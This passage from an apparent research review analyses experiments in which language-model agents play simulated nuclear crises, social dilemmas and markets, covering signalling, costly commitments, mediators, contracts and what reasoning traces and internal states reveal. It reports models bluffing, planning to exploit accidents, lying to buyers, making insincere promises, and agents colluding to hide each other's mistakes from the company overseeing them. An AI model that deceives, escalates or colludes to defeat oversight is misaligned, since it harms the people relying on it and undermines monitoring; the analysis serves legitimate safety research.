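A threat can fail because the other side does not believe it, or believes it and fights anyway. Payne's 21 nuclear crises include both kinds of failure. The players chose their public signals and actions at the same time, so it appears that neither could read the other's signal before acting. As in Chupilkin's game, a signal could influence only later turns.

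Signals matched actions about 70 per cent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were consistent in 72 to 75 per cent of turns, while Gemini 3 Flash was consistent in half. The direction of a mismatch matters more than how often it happens, because an agent that does less than it threatened has bluffed, while one that does more has surprised its opponent. The table shows Claude's record. On Payne's scale, nuclear signalling such as alerts starts at 125, tactical nuclear weapon use starts at 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

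| Severity of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More severe than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as cunning, with Claude building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Some of the pattern comes from sorting turns by the severity of the action. Even an agent that picked its signals and actions at random would usually exceed its signals when it took its most extreme actions, because most signals would be milder. But chance would not produce an 84 per cent match between signals and actions at low severity, and the private texts that Payne quotes show Claude deliberately going beyond what it expected its opponent to do.

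Opponents did not become much more suspicious of Claude. They judged its signals "highly credible" in 51 per cent of assessments and not credible in 8 per cent, almost the same as for GPT-5.2. Gemini's actions exceeded its signals at every level, and opponents judged its signals highly credible in 21 per cent of assessments and not credible in another 21 per cent.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that involved tactical nuclear use or worse. These figures cover more than threats, because the actions range from alerts to actual strikes. Payne also gives no rate for conventional moves. If opponents de-escalated after only 10 per cent of those, nuclear moves would look like a fairly effective deterrent.

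Accidents gave the models a chance to use signals for reassurance. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more severe one, and only that player knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. A peaceful agent would want to explain the accident, but in the passages Payne quotes, models planned to profit from it, for example by letting the opponent mistake it for recklessness.

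### How a reputation for restraint can invite attack

In crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and followed through. Its opponents believed it, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Payne concludes that the opponents escalated because they trusted it not to hit back.

Game theory predicts this in a Prisoner's Dilemma but not in a Stag Hunt, and Payne's crises were closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Every game ended with a winner, so two players that kept the peace could not both do well. A message that builds trust can prevent conflict only if the listener prefers peace to an easy victory.

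A peaceful reputation also made GPT-5.2's real threats hard to believe. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 built up a record of restraint over 18 turns against Gemini. On turn 18, it signalled a severity of 350 but acted at only 80. On turn 19, it signalled a nuclear campaign at 725 and chose the same level of action. An accident then raised the action to 1,000. Gemini had expected a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not doing what it said.

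Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. But GPT-5.2 did not lie on the decisive turn, because its last signal matched its choice. Gemini had learned from earlier bluffs to ignore GPT-5.2's signals, so an honest warning would have done little good even if it had arrived in time.

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with deadlines but lost every game without one. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. The models also received descriptions of the leaders they were playing, one of whom was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some of their bluster may have come from those roles.

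Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a war when both sides have it. The evidence comes from the games in which each model played itself.

| Self-play game | Credibility of both sides | First reached nuclear level | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two GPT-5.2 agents were as credible as the two Claude agents, but they never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Credibility therefore can't explain why Claude's game escalated so fast. The content of the signals is a more likely explanation, since believable threats and believable restraint have different effects. However, there was only one game per model, and the scenarios differed.

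### Weighing broken promises against the case for communication

None of this shows that communication causes conflict. Models could send signals in every one of Payne's games, so the experiment can't show whether they would have fought less without them. Both studies of promise-breaking have the same limitation, because every game included announcements.

Promises can slightly increase cooperation even when a model breaks most of them. In the Diner's Dilemma with assigned announcements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ordered the cheap dish, the cooperative choice, in 3 of the 12 scenarios in which it had promised to, and in none of the 12 in which it had announced the expensive one.

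Promises need to be more reliable when a group cannot recover from a broken one. A group in a public goods game can survive an occasional defection, but the first attack in Chupilkin's game is final. Suppose two agents promise peace in each of ten rounds, and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word each time. If these chances are independent, the probability that neither ever attacks is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. War would therefore break out in about 64 per cent of games, roughly as often as in Chupilkin's games without messages. Even if agents broke their promises only 1.1 per cent of the time, as neutral Gemma agents did, war would break out in about one game in five.

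The evidence more strongly challenges the claim that messages work by building trust. Llama agents cooperated while rating each other as liars, GPT-5.2 agents came to announce their defections honestly, and opponents that trusted GPT-5.2's restraint attacked it. Honest messages help an agent predict what the other side will do, but the agent's payoffs and habits determine whether it responds with restraint. The case for communication is therefore strongest in games like the Stag Hunt, where an agent has reason to hold back if it believes the other side will.

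## Costly signals, reputations and binding commitments

A hostile agent can promise peace as easily as a peaceful one. A costly signal can tell them apart if only the peaceful agent is willing to send it.

### What a signal has to cost

Suppose a sender can pay an amount c to send a signal. The other agent holds back if it sees the signal and attacks if it doesn't. Let H be what a hostile sender gains when the other agent believes it to be peaceful, and F what a peaceful sender gains. The hostile sender stays silent if c is above H, and the peaceful sender pays if c is below F. The signal therefore separates them when

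H < c < F.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a sender that the other agent distrusts gets 1, because both attack. A hostile sender that is trusted attacks and gets 5, so it gains H = 4 from being trusted. In a one-shot game, a peaceful sender that is trusted gets 3, so it gains F = 2. A signal that only peaceful senders would send must cost more than 4 and less than 2, which is impossible. The hostile sender would always accept a higher cost than the peaceful one, because it gains more from being trusted.

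Suppose the game now continues with a probability of 0.8 after each round, while war still ends all payoffs and one peaceful round still secures peace. A trusted peaceful sender can then expect 15, so F = 14. For a hostile sender that cares only about the present round, H is still 4, so any cost between 4 and 14 separates the two types. At a cost of 6, the peaceful sender ends up with 9, while the hostile sender would end up with −1 and does better to stay silent.

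In general, F is 3/(1 − d) − 1, which exceeds 4 when d is above 0.4. A promise of peace also becomes self-committing at that threshold. The cost gives hostile senders a reason not to make such a promise, which they would otherwise lack.

A language model agent that does not compare payoffs, however, might pay for a signal and then attack anyway.

### Costs paid in advance and costs paid on betrayal

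*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as punishment by voters at home. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying one's hands to Schelling's work in the 1950s.

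In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon's leaders are trying to show that they will fight, but the same distinction applies to promises of peace.

A sunk cost is wasteful, since the peaceful sender in the example has to give up more than 4 of its 15 points. A penalty for attacking costs a peaceful agent nothing. Suppose an agent in the one-shot game puts down a deposit of 2.5 points, which it loses if it attacks. Its payoffs become:

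| Own choice | Other does nothing | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The agent now does better by holding back, whatever the other agent does. An opponent that has put down no deposit can exploit this, because it still gets 5 by attacking and only 3 by holding back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents therefore have to put down deposits, or each agent's deposit has to depend on the other's. In a Stag Hunt, one deposit can be enough, because an opponent that is sure the agent will hold back prefers to hold back too.

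Deposits would also suit Chupilkin's game, because the program could still take the attacker's deposit after the first attack had ended play.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied costly signals to reassurance, the attempt to convince a distrustful rival that one is trustworthy. In Kydd's account, a state can do this with a conciliatory gesture, such as a one-sided arms cut. The gesture has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make it, but if it is too large, a trustworthy state may not dare to make it either.

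Restraint in an early round is good evidence of peaceful intent only if a hostile agent would do better by attacking at once. Suppose two agents play a preliminary round in which every payoff is s times its value in the main round. The partner holds back in the preliminary round, and again in the main round only if the other agent also held back. A hostile agent gets 5s and then 1 if it attacks at once, or 3s and then 5 if it waits until the main round. Attacking at once is better only if s is above 2, so restraint is good evidence only if the stakes in the preliminary round are more than twice as high as in the main round. At lower stakes, a hostile agent does better by waiting, and Payne interprets Claude's behaviour in the simulated nuclear crises in much this way.

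### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. They excluded cheap talk because defection remains the dominant choice in a one-shot dilemma even when agents can talk first.

Agents under repetition see the last three rounds with the same partner. Under reputation, each agent meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps an agent tell selfish defections from justified punishment.

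A mediator is a program that agents can let decide for them, following a public rule. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a good rule is to hold back for both agents if both delegate, and to attack on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. If its partner stays out and attacks, an agent gets 1 by delegating, which is the most it could get in that case.

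A contract commits agents to pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose an agent that attacks a peaceful partner must pay that partner 2.5 points. The attacker keeps 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get from peace, and the victim gets 2.5 instead of 0. Each agent then does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Unlike the deposit, the payment also compensates an agent that holds back while the other attacks.

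The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

Tewolde and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two less familiar games. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, both earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

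The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents get if all defect and 100 is what they get if all cooperate. These are rescaled from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report for each game.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
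| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Contracts did best overall, mainly because they worked so well in the public goods game, where retaliation in a repeated game also hurts cooperators. Repetition did best in the Trust Game.

The next table uses the same scale to show how each model did, averaged over the four games and over partners of every kind.

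| Mechanism | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 9 | 13 | 14 | −13 | 9 |
| Repetition | 62 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 50 | 54 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 38 | 28 | 20 | 33 | 34 | 40 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 27 | 15 | 9 | 28 | 26 | 32 |
| Mediator | 86 | 87 | 85 | 76 | 24 | 58 |
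| Contract | 56 | 106 | 114 | 83 | 45 | 78 |

GPT-4o scored below zero without a mechanism because it cooperated about half the time in most games, while the newer models almost always defected. It also often failed to delegate to mediators. Gemini scored above 100 under contracts because it collected payments from other agents. Claude's low score there comes mostly from the public goods game, where its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

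They also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. Average payoffs then rose to 99 or 100 under repetition, mediation and contracts. Much of the difference in payoffs between these mechanisms therefore depends on which models are in the population.

Reputation worked surprisingly badly as a signal. A good record helps only if others reward it, and these models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Gossip worked much better in Zhu and colleagues' donation game, perhaps because models need judgements in words, rather than a list of past moves, to form a reputation.

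The success of mediators and contracts is hard to reconcile with the claim that cooperation depends on trust and reciprocity. Agents rarely mentioned trust when explaining their choices under these two mechanisms, and they had little need for it because the program enforced every agreement perfectly. Outside a simulation, agents would need someone to enforce their agreements.

### Backing a claim with a deposit

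Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a deposit in a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o. A good item costs 4 dollars to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A poor item costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. Sellers can advertise either kind as good, and buyers discover the true quality only after paying. A seller earns 4 dollars by selling a good item honestly and 6 by selling a poor item as good, which leaves the buyer 4 worse off.

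In one version of the market, the advertisement is a plain announcement, and buyers can only rate sellers afterwards. In the other, sellers can also attach a warrant, an 8-dollar deposit on a claim of good quality. If the claim is false, the buyer can challenge it for 1 dollar and receive the deposit. A truthful seller gets the deposit back, so the warrant commits the seller to the claim without wasting money. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a seller who lies under a warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars. When p is above one quarter, this is less than the 4 dollars an honest seller earns.

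| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Poor items sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False sales fell from 13 to 3 per cent of all sales, and both sides earned more.

The totals also indicate that the remaining lies went unpunished. An honest sale benefits seller and buyer equally, while an unpunished lie leaves the seller 10 dollars ahead of the buyer. With warrants, the sellers' total was 140 dollars higher than the buyers', exactly what 14 unpunished lies would produce. Unless the totals leave out forfeited deposits, no seller lost one, so the remaining false claims either had no warrant or went unchallenged.

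That makes the result harder to explain by incentives. Every item on sale sold, with or without a warrant, so a selfish seller could have lied about everything and left the warrants off. Lei and colleagues calculate that selfish sellers would lie about every item in the ratings-only market. GPT-4o lied much less than that even without warrants, and even less when warrants were available. The rules about warrants may have made honesty more prominent in the agents' reasoning, as the description of a message channel may have done in Chupilkin's game.

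Lei and colleagues also put sellers under financial pressure through messages on a channel the sellers shared. Warrants reduced false sales to 0 under higher fees and 1 under debt, but there were still 8 in a price war. In the ratings-only market, there were 7 to 10 false sales under all three pressures, far fewer than the 46 in the market without a channel. Talking to other sellers may have made the agents more honest, but the channel and the pressure were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

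Checking claims at random can discourage lying, much as a deposit can. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, studied a trader that has to persuade a risk manager to approve its proposals, with GPT-4.1 in both roles. If a successful lie gains V, a detected one loses L and the chance of detection is p, the trader gains nothing on average by lying when p(V + L) is at least V, ignoring the effort of writing the explanation. Approvals collapsed when the trader could not attach claims that the risk manager could check, but this was to be expected because the risk manager was instructed to reject most borderline proposals without such claims. When the trader could attach them, bad approvals stayed rare however often the risk manager checked, which suggests that the format of the claims mattered more than the threat of an audit.

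### Agents that can read each other's programs

Agents could also commit themselves by showing each other the programs that will act for them. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other's code before choosing a move. A player can then promise to hold back only if the other side does, which avoids the weakness of a one-sided deposit.

The simplest such program is CliqueBot, which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. However, CliqueBot also defects when the difference in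 code is harmless, such as a renamed variable.

DupocBot is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't, so no program can exploit it.

Two DupocBots can cooperate with each other even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both DupocBots cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists, as long as the programs search far enough.

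Nobody can yet prove such things about a large language model's own computation, but the model can write a short program to play for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when scrambled names hid the code's purpose. However, it is easier to predict how a program treats a partner that always cooperates than how it responds to one that defects.

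Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs for ten successive matches of ten rounds each. Before each new match, an agent could study its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population, all-cooperative groups were stable, but so were all-deceptive ones.

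The programs made surprisingly little use of their access to the opponent's code. They inspected it most in the first match and much less after that, as the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both other types. The cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore come more from ordinary reciprocity than from readable code, and repeating the game with hidden code would show how much the readable code contributes.

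### When cooperation harms someone else

The same tools can help agents work together against a third party. Suppose a company uses two AI agents to check each other's work. If each gains by reporting the other's mistakes, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they cooperate with each other, the company never hears about the mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion, meaning that agents coordinate on an outcome that benefits them but defeats the purpose of their arrangement.

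In November 2026 they reported how such cooperation depends on transparency. They measure transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that a signal removes. They used eight small programs, including DupocBot. Each program cooperates if it is sufficiently confident that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signal showed how similarly they behaved, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 per cent confidence, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the signal showed how similar their code was. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only under full transparency.

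A small increase in what agents know about each other could therefore produce collusion quite suddenly. But the exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumed answer to an unsolved question about the length of proofs. If that assumption is wrong, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Language models are also much harder to predict than these programs.

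Two agents' payoffs are not enough to distinguish peace from collusion, because in both cases each agent goes from 1 point to 3. The difference is who bears the loss. In the Traveller's Dilemma, the two sellers cooperate by both charging 5 instead of 2. If they have real customers, the customers pay the difference, and *CoopEval* is counting price-fixing as success. When two agents stop attacking each other, they bear the loss themselves, because each gives up its chance to exploit the other.

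To check for collusion, an experimenter can add the third party's payoff to the table. Suppose two agents at war get 1 each while a neighbour gets 3. If they make peace and the neighbour still gets 3, their gain has not harmed the neighbour. If they make peace in order to attack the neighbour together, they may get 3 each while the neighbour falls to 0. The total still rises from 5 to 6, so total welfare alone would not reveal the collusion.

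Agents that cooperate can hurt an outsider without colluding, as when peace reduces an arms dealer's sales. The difference depends on whether the outsider loses something the agents were supposed to protect or only a chance to profit from their conflict. Chupilkin's three-agent games had no message channel, so they cannot show which kind of cooperation messages would produce. If only two of the agents could exchange messages and every agent could choose whom to attack, the games would show whether those two made peace with everyone or only with each other.

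## What private reasoning reveals about strategy

An agent that attacks may then write that it did so because it feared an attack. If such explanations are reliable, researchers could use them to answer questions that choices alone leave open, such as whether an attack came from fear or greed, and whether messages work by building trust.

An agent's private explanation can support three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that the text expresses a strategic logic, such as preemption, which anyone can check by reading it. The second is that the text predicts the action, so a reader who saw only the reasons could tell what the agent would do. The third is that the reasoning causes the action, so changing the reasoning would change the choice. The text could predict an attack that has some other cause, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it.

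### The reasons that agents gave

Chupilkin sorted the agents' private texts by their dominant logic, using rules based on phrases that the agents often repeated. For example, references to avoiding the worst outcome counted as precautionary or preemptive reasoning.

| Logic | Example | Share at baseline | Share in another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution or preemption | "if any would attack, attacking avoids my worst" (GPT-5) | 27.9% | 34.4% with three agents |
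| Cooperation under an unknown horizon | "test if we can establish a mutually beneficial pattern" (Sonnet) | 50.8% | 41.1% with three agents |
| Trust or signalling | "Agent A signaled cooperation in period 1 and I cooperated" (GPT-5 Mini) | 5.1% | 14.0% with messages |
| Backward induction | "the last-period incentive is to ATTACK" (GPT-5) | 1.2% | 27.3% with a known length |

The other 15 per cent of baseline texts fitted none of these categories.

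Chupilkin concludes that the presence of a third agent drew the models' attention to vulnerability and that messages drew it to maintaining trust, but warns that the private reasoning texts do not directly show a model's thinking.

The agents do name these logics in their texts, but the categories are too broad to separate fear from greed. Just before the words quoted in the table, the GPT-5 agent wrote that attacking would give it its best outcome if the others did nothing, so the same sentence contains both a greedy reason and a fearful one. Another GPT-5 agent's maximin argument also counts as precaution, although an agent can use that argument without expecting an attack. The categories overlap in peaceful texts too. The Sonnet agent said it was holding back "to signal cooperation", so its text could have been classed as signalling.

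### Preemptive reasons for holding back

Peaceful games last longer, so most of the private texts come from them, as do most of the messages. Based on the game counts, peaceful games account for about 560 of the 666 texts at baseline and about 920 of the 990 with messages.

The phrase rules classified about 186 of the baseline texts as precautionary or preemptive, but agents attacked only 79 times in those games. Even if every attack came with one of these texts, at least 107 of the texts came from agents that held back, so the label is a poor predictor of attacks. Those agents may have described the danger and accepted it, or the rules may have misclassified their texts.

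The rise in preemptive texts with a third agent may not show any change in how agents reasoned. Suppose that every attack comes with a preemptive text, and that agents that hold back write one 18 per cent of the time (107 of 587 at baseline). The three-agent games produced about 738 texts and 149 attacks, so the expected number of preemptive texts is

149 + 0.18 × 589 ≈ 255.

That is about 35 per cent of the texts, close to the 34.4 per cent that Chupilkin reports. If only four in five attacks came with such a text, the same method would predict 33 per cent. Agents may therefore have attacked more often without any change in what they wrote when they attacked or in what they wrote when they held back. Fear could still have caused the extra attacks, but the rise in preemptive texts adds little evidence that it did.

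If the same habits held in the games with messages, where agents attacked only 41 times, the preemptive share would fall to about 22 per cent.

### Why trust appears more often with messages

The greater number of peaceful periods explains little of the rise in texts about trust. About 34 baseline texts were about trust. Even if they all came from peaceful games, and agents wrote about trust at the same rate in the peaceful games with messages, the share would rise only from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent, well short of the observed 14 per cent.

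The mix of models could explain much more. Sonnet wrote 400 texts in each version, which was 60 per cent of the total at baseline but only 40 per cent with messages. Gemini's texts from peaceful games increased from 40 to 200. If all 34 baseline texts about trust came from Gemini's peaceful games, the same rate would give 170 such texts with messages, or 17 per cent of the total. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but a milder version is consistent with the pooled shares.

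Agents with a communication channel also have more reason to use signalling terms, because they have messages to discuss. Agents see their own earlier reasoning, so a phrase from the second period can easily recur in the third and fourth. Twenty texts from one peaceful game are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

A fairer comparison would use only the texts from period 1 and analyse each model separately. Each model wrote 40 of these in every two-agent version, regardless of how its games ended, and no agent had yet read a message or its own earlier reasoning. The people sorting the texts should not know which version each text came from, and should compare attackers with attackers and peaceful agents with peaceful agents.

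This would also help explain why agents with a channel made more peaceful first moves. If they held back because they expected to talk later, the first texts from Gemini and GPT-5 Mini should mention the channel or the other agent's future messages. They might mention neither if the longer prompt simply encouraged cooperation.

### A choice followed by its explanation

The reply format Chupilkin requires puts the action before the private reasoning, so a model that writes the fields in order has already written "ATTACK" when it begins to explain why. Chupilkin nevertheless describes the private texts as a record of what agents considered immediately before choosing.

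The explanation may still be accurate. Some models reason at length before they begin their reply, and the reasoning field could summarize that work. It could also be a plausible justification for a choice the model made on other grounds, and there is no way to tell which from the text alone.

An explanation can affect an agent's later choices because it becomes part of the agent's record. In the baseline games, though, all but one of the wars began in period 1, when the record was empty. These games also offer little chance to test whether an explanation predicts the next move, because at most two of the 506 choices after period 1 were attacks, and a reader who always predicted restraint would almost always be right.

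An experimenter could rerun the first period with the models writing their action before their reasons. If attacks became more or less common, that would show that writing the reasons first had affected the choice of action. If the attack rate stayed the same, the models may have chosen an action before writing either field.

### A model that reasons before it acts

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model played 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round and showed the last ten rounds. The opponents were simple programs, and the model was not told which one it faced.

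The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it faced and one about whether it would cooperate or defect. They used the probability the model gave to each answer to track how its belief and its intended action changed over the course of the reasoning.

| Opponent | Best move | Opponent identified, before reasoning | Opponent identified, after reasoning | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
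|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | Defect | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until it retaliates, then defect | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning clearly changed what the model was going to do. This is much better evidence that reasoning causes actions than an explanation written after the choice would be.

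Beliefs also tended to change before actions did. The model's belief typically settled 29 per cent of the way through the text against an opponent that always defected, and 88 per cent of the way through against tit-for-tat. Its intended action settled at about 98 per cent, whoever the opponent was. To test this order statistically, the researchers checked whether a change in belief helped to predict the next change in action, and vice versa. Belief was the better predictor for every opponent, although the differences were small, at 0.03 to 0.17 in standardised units.

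The model's belief about its opponent may have settled first without causing its choice of move, because the model usually reviewed the history, identified the opponent and then compared payoffs. The researchers therefore also deleted sentences one at a time and measured how the model's predictions for the following sentences changed. In one game, deleting a sentence which noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds changed the predictions for later sentences about who the opponent was. This shows that some sentences shape the reasoning that follows. Deleting a sentence and letting the model finish its reasoning again would show whether that sentence also changes the final move.

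Some of the improvement in play may come from a general drift towards defection rather than from skill. In the table, reasoning raised the model's likelihood of defecting against the four opponents other than grim trigger from 27 to 34 per cent to between 65 and 94 per cent. Defection happened to be the right choice against three of them. Against the random opponent, the model played well even though it usually failed to identify what it was facing.

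### How reasoning can undo reciprocity

Tit-for-tat is the only opponent in the table that rewards continued cooperation and cooperates again once a defecting player does. It is also the only one against which reasoning made the model play worse. In 94.6 per cent of the cases where the model ended a round with the wrong account of this opponent's strategy, it had given the right one earlier in the same text.

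In round 17 of one game, the model considered whether the opponent was using tit-for-tat, but soon reasoned that it might be trying to punish or exploit the model, and defected. Tit-for-tat copies a defection in the next round, which gives the model another hostile move to respond to. Across games, the probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 73 per cent in the last ten.

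When the opponent copies the model's defections, the model treats them as signs of hostility. This resembles the spiral of fear between Schelling's householder and burglar, except that the opponent feels no alarm. It isn't always a mistake in reasoning, since ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat or always defects.

Messages might help with this problem. If the tit-for-tat program could send the truthful message "I copy your last move," and the model believed it, the model would have a reason to try cooperating again, even after a long run of defections. The experiment had no messages, but an experimenter could easily add this one and test whether the model's belief and action both changed.

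The results may not carry over to other settings, because they come from tests of one moderate-sized model against programs that never adapted their strategies. In the first period of Chupilkin's game, agents also have no history on which to base a belief about the other agent, so any such belief must come from the prompt or from training.

### Motives that stay unwritten

In the same experiment, Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for ideas that affected the DeepSeek model's internal states but did not appear in its text. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a state in one of the model's layers makes more likely later on. At each point in the text, they recorded the top 20 words and checked them for seven families of related terms.

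The unwritten rate measures how often words appeared inside the model during a round but never in that round's text. It was 96.9 per cent for words such as "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive", 73.9 per cent for words about exploitation, 70.6 per cent for words about punishment, and only 2.4 per cent for words about reciprocity.

If these words reflect real motives, counting phrases in private texts will overstate reciprocity and understate fear. Chupilkin's coding cannot detect a fear that an agent doesn't write down.

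But a model can express a motive without using the particular words the lens finds. It could write that its opponent might take advantage of it without using "sucker" or "naive". The lens also has many chances to find a match, because it lists 20 words at every point in a long text. Some of the words are ambiguous too. The lens found words about exploitation in 22.7 per cent of the sections into which the researchers divided each text when the opponent always cooperated, but in only 13.9 per cent when the opponent always defected. The model may sometimes have been considering how to exploit the other player rather than fearing exploitation itself.

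Nobody has tested whether these hidden concepts cause defection. The researchers suggest removing them from the model's internal states at the point where its belief settles. If the model then cooperated more with tit-for-tat, the case that an unwritten fear causes defection would be much stronger.

### Sincere and insincere promises in Gemma

In their Gemma study, Tirapongprasert and colleagues directly compared private text with internal states, using the deceptive agents from the Prisoner's Dilemma with accidents. They examined 1,261 rounds in which an agent's message promised cooperation but the move that took effect was a defection. The agent had chosen to defect in 1,236 of these rounds, and in the other 25 it had chosen to cooperate but the program had reversed its move.

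They then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort cases into groups, to tell the deliberate defections from the accidental ones. A classifier that labelled every case deliberate would be right 98 per cent of the time without having learned anything, so the researchers used AUC (area under the curve) instead. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen deliberate case a higher score than a randomly chosen accidental one. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives 1.00.

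| What the classifier could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words in the agent's private reasoning | 0.50 |
| Words in its public message | 0.65 |
| Facts from the prompt, such as persona and past moves | 0.76 |
| Internal state as the agent declared its move | 1.00 |

The experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues does not establish that deceptive intent is present in the model's internal states or that it is absent from the model's private reasoning, although they conclude both.

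The internal state is recorded as the agent declares its move. The two groups differ in which move the agent declared, so reading the word "Cooperate" or "Defect" at that point would also separate them perfectly. Agents write their messages after choosing, so the state may represent only the choice to defect, not a plan to lie about it. A better test would compare agents that defect and admit it with agents that defect and promise cooperation, using states from earlier in the reasoning or from when the agent writes its message.

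The result for private text is also uncertain, because there are only 25 accidental cases. The AUC is based on 30,900 pairs, but every pair includes one of those 25. Ranking one of them wrongly against every deliberate case would lower the AUC by 0.04. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.65, so the text could contain a modest signal. The classifier also counted only single words and pairs of words, and it learned from about 20 accidental cases at a time, so a person reading whole sentences might do better.

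Still, it is surprising that the classifier did no better than chance. Agents were asked to think step by step before choosing, and reasoning that leads to cooperation would probably use different words from reasoning that leads to defection.

### Lies in plans and silence in explanations

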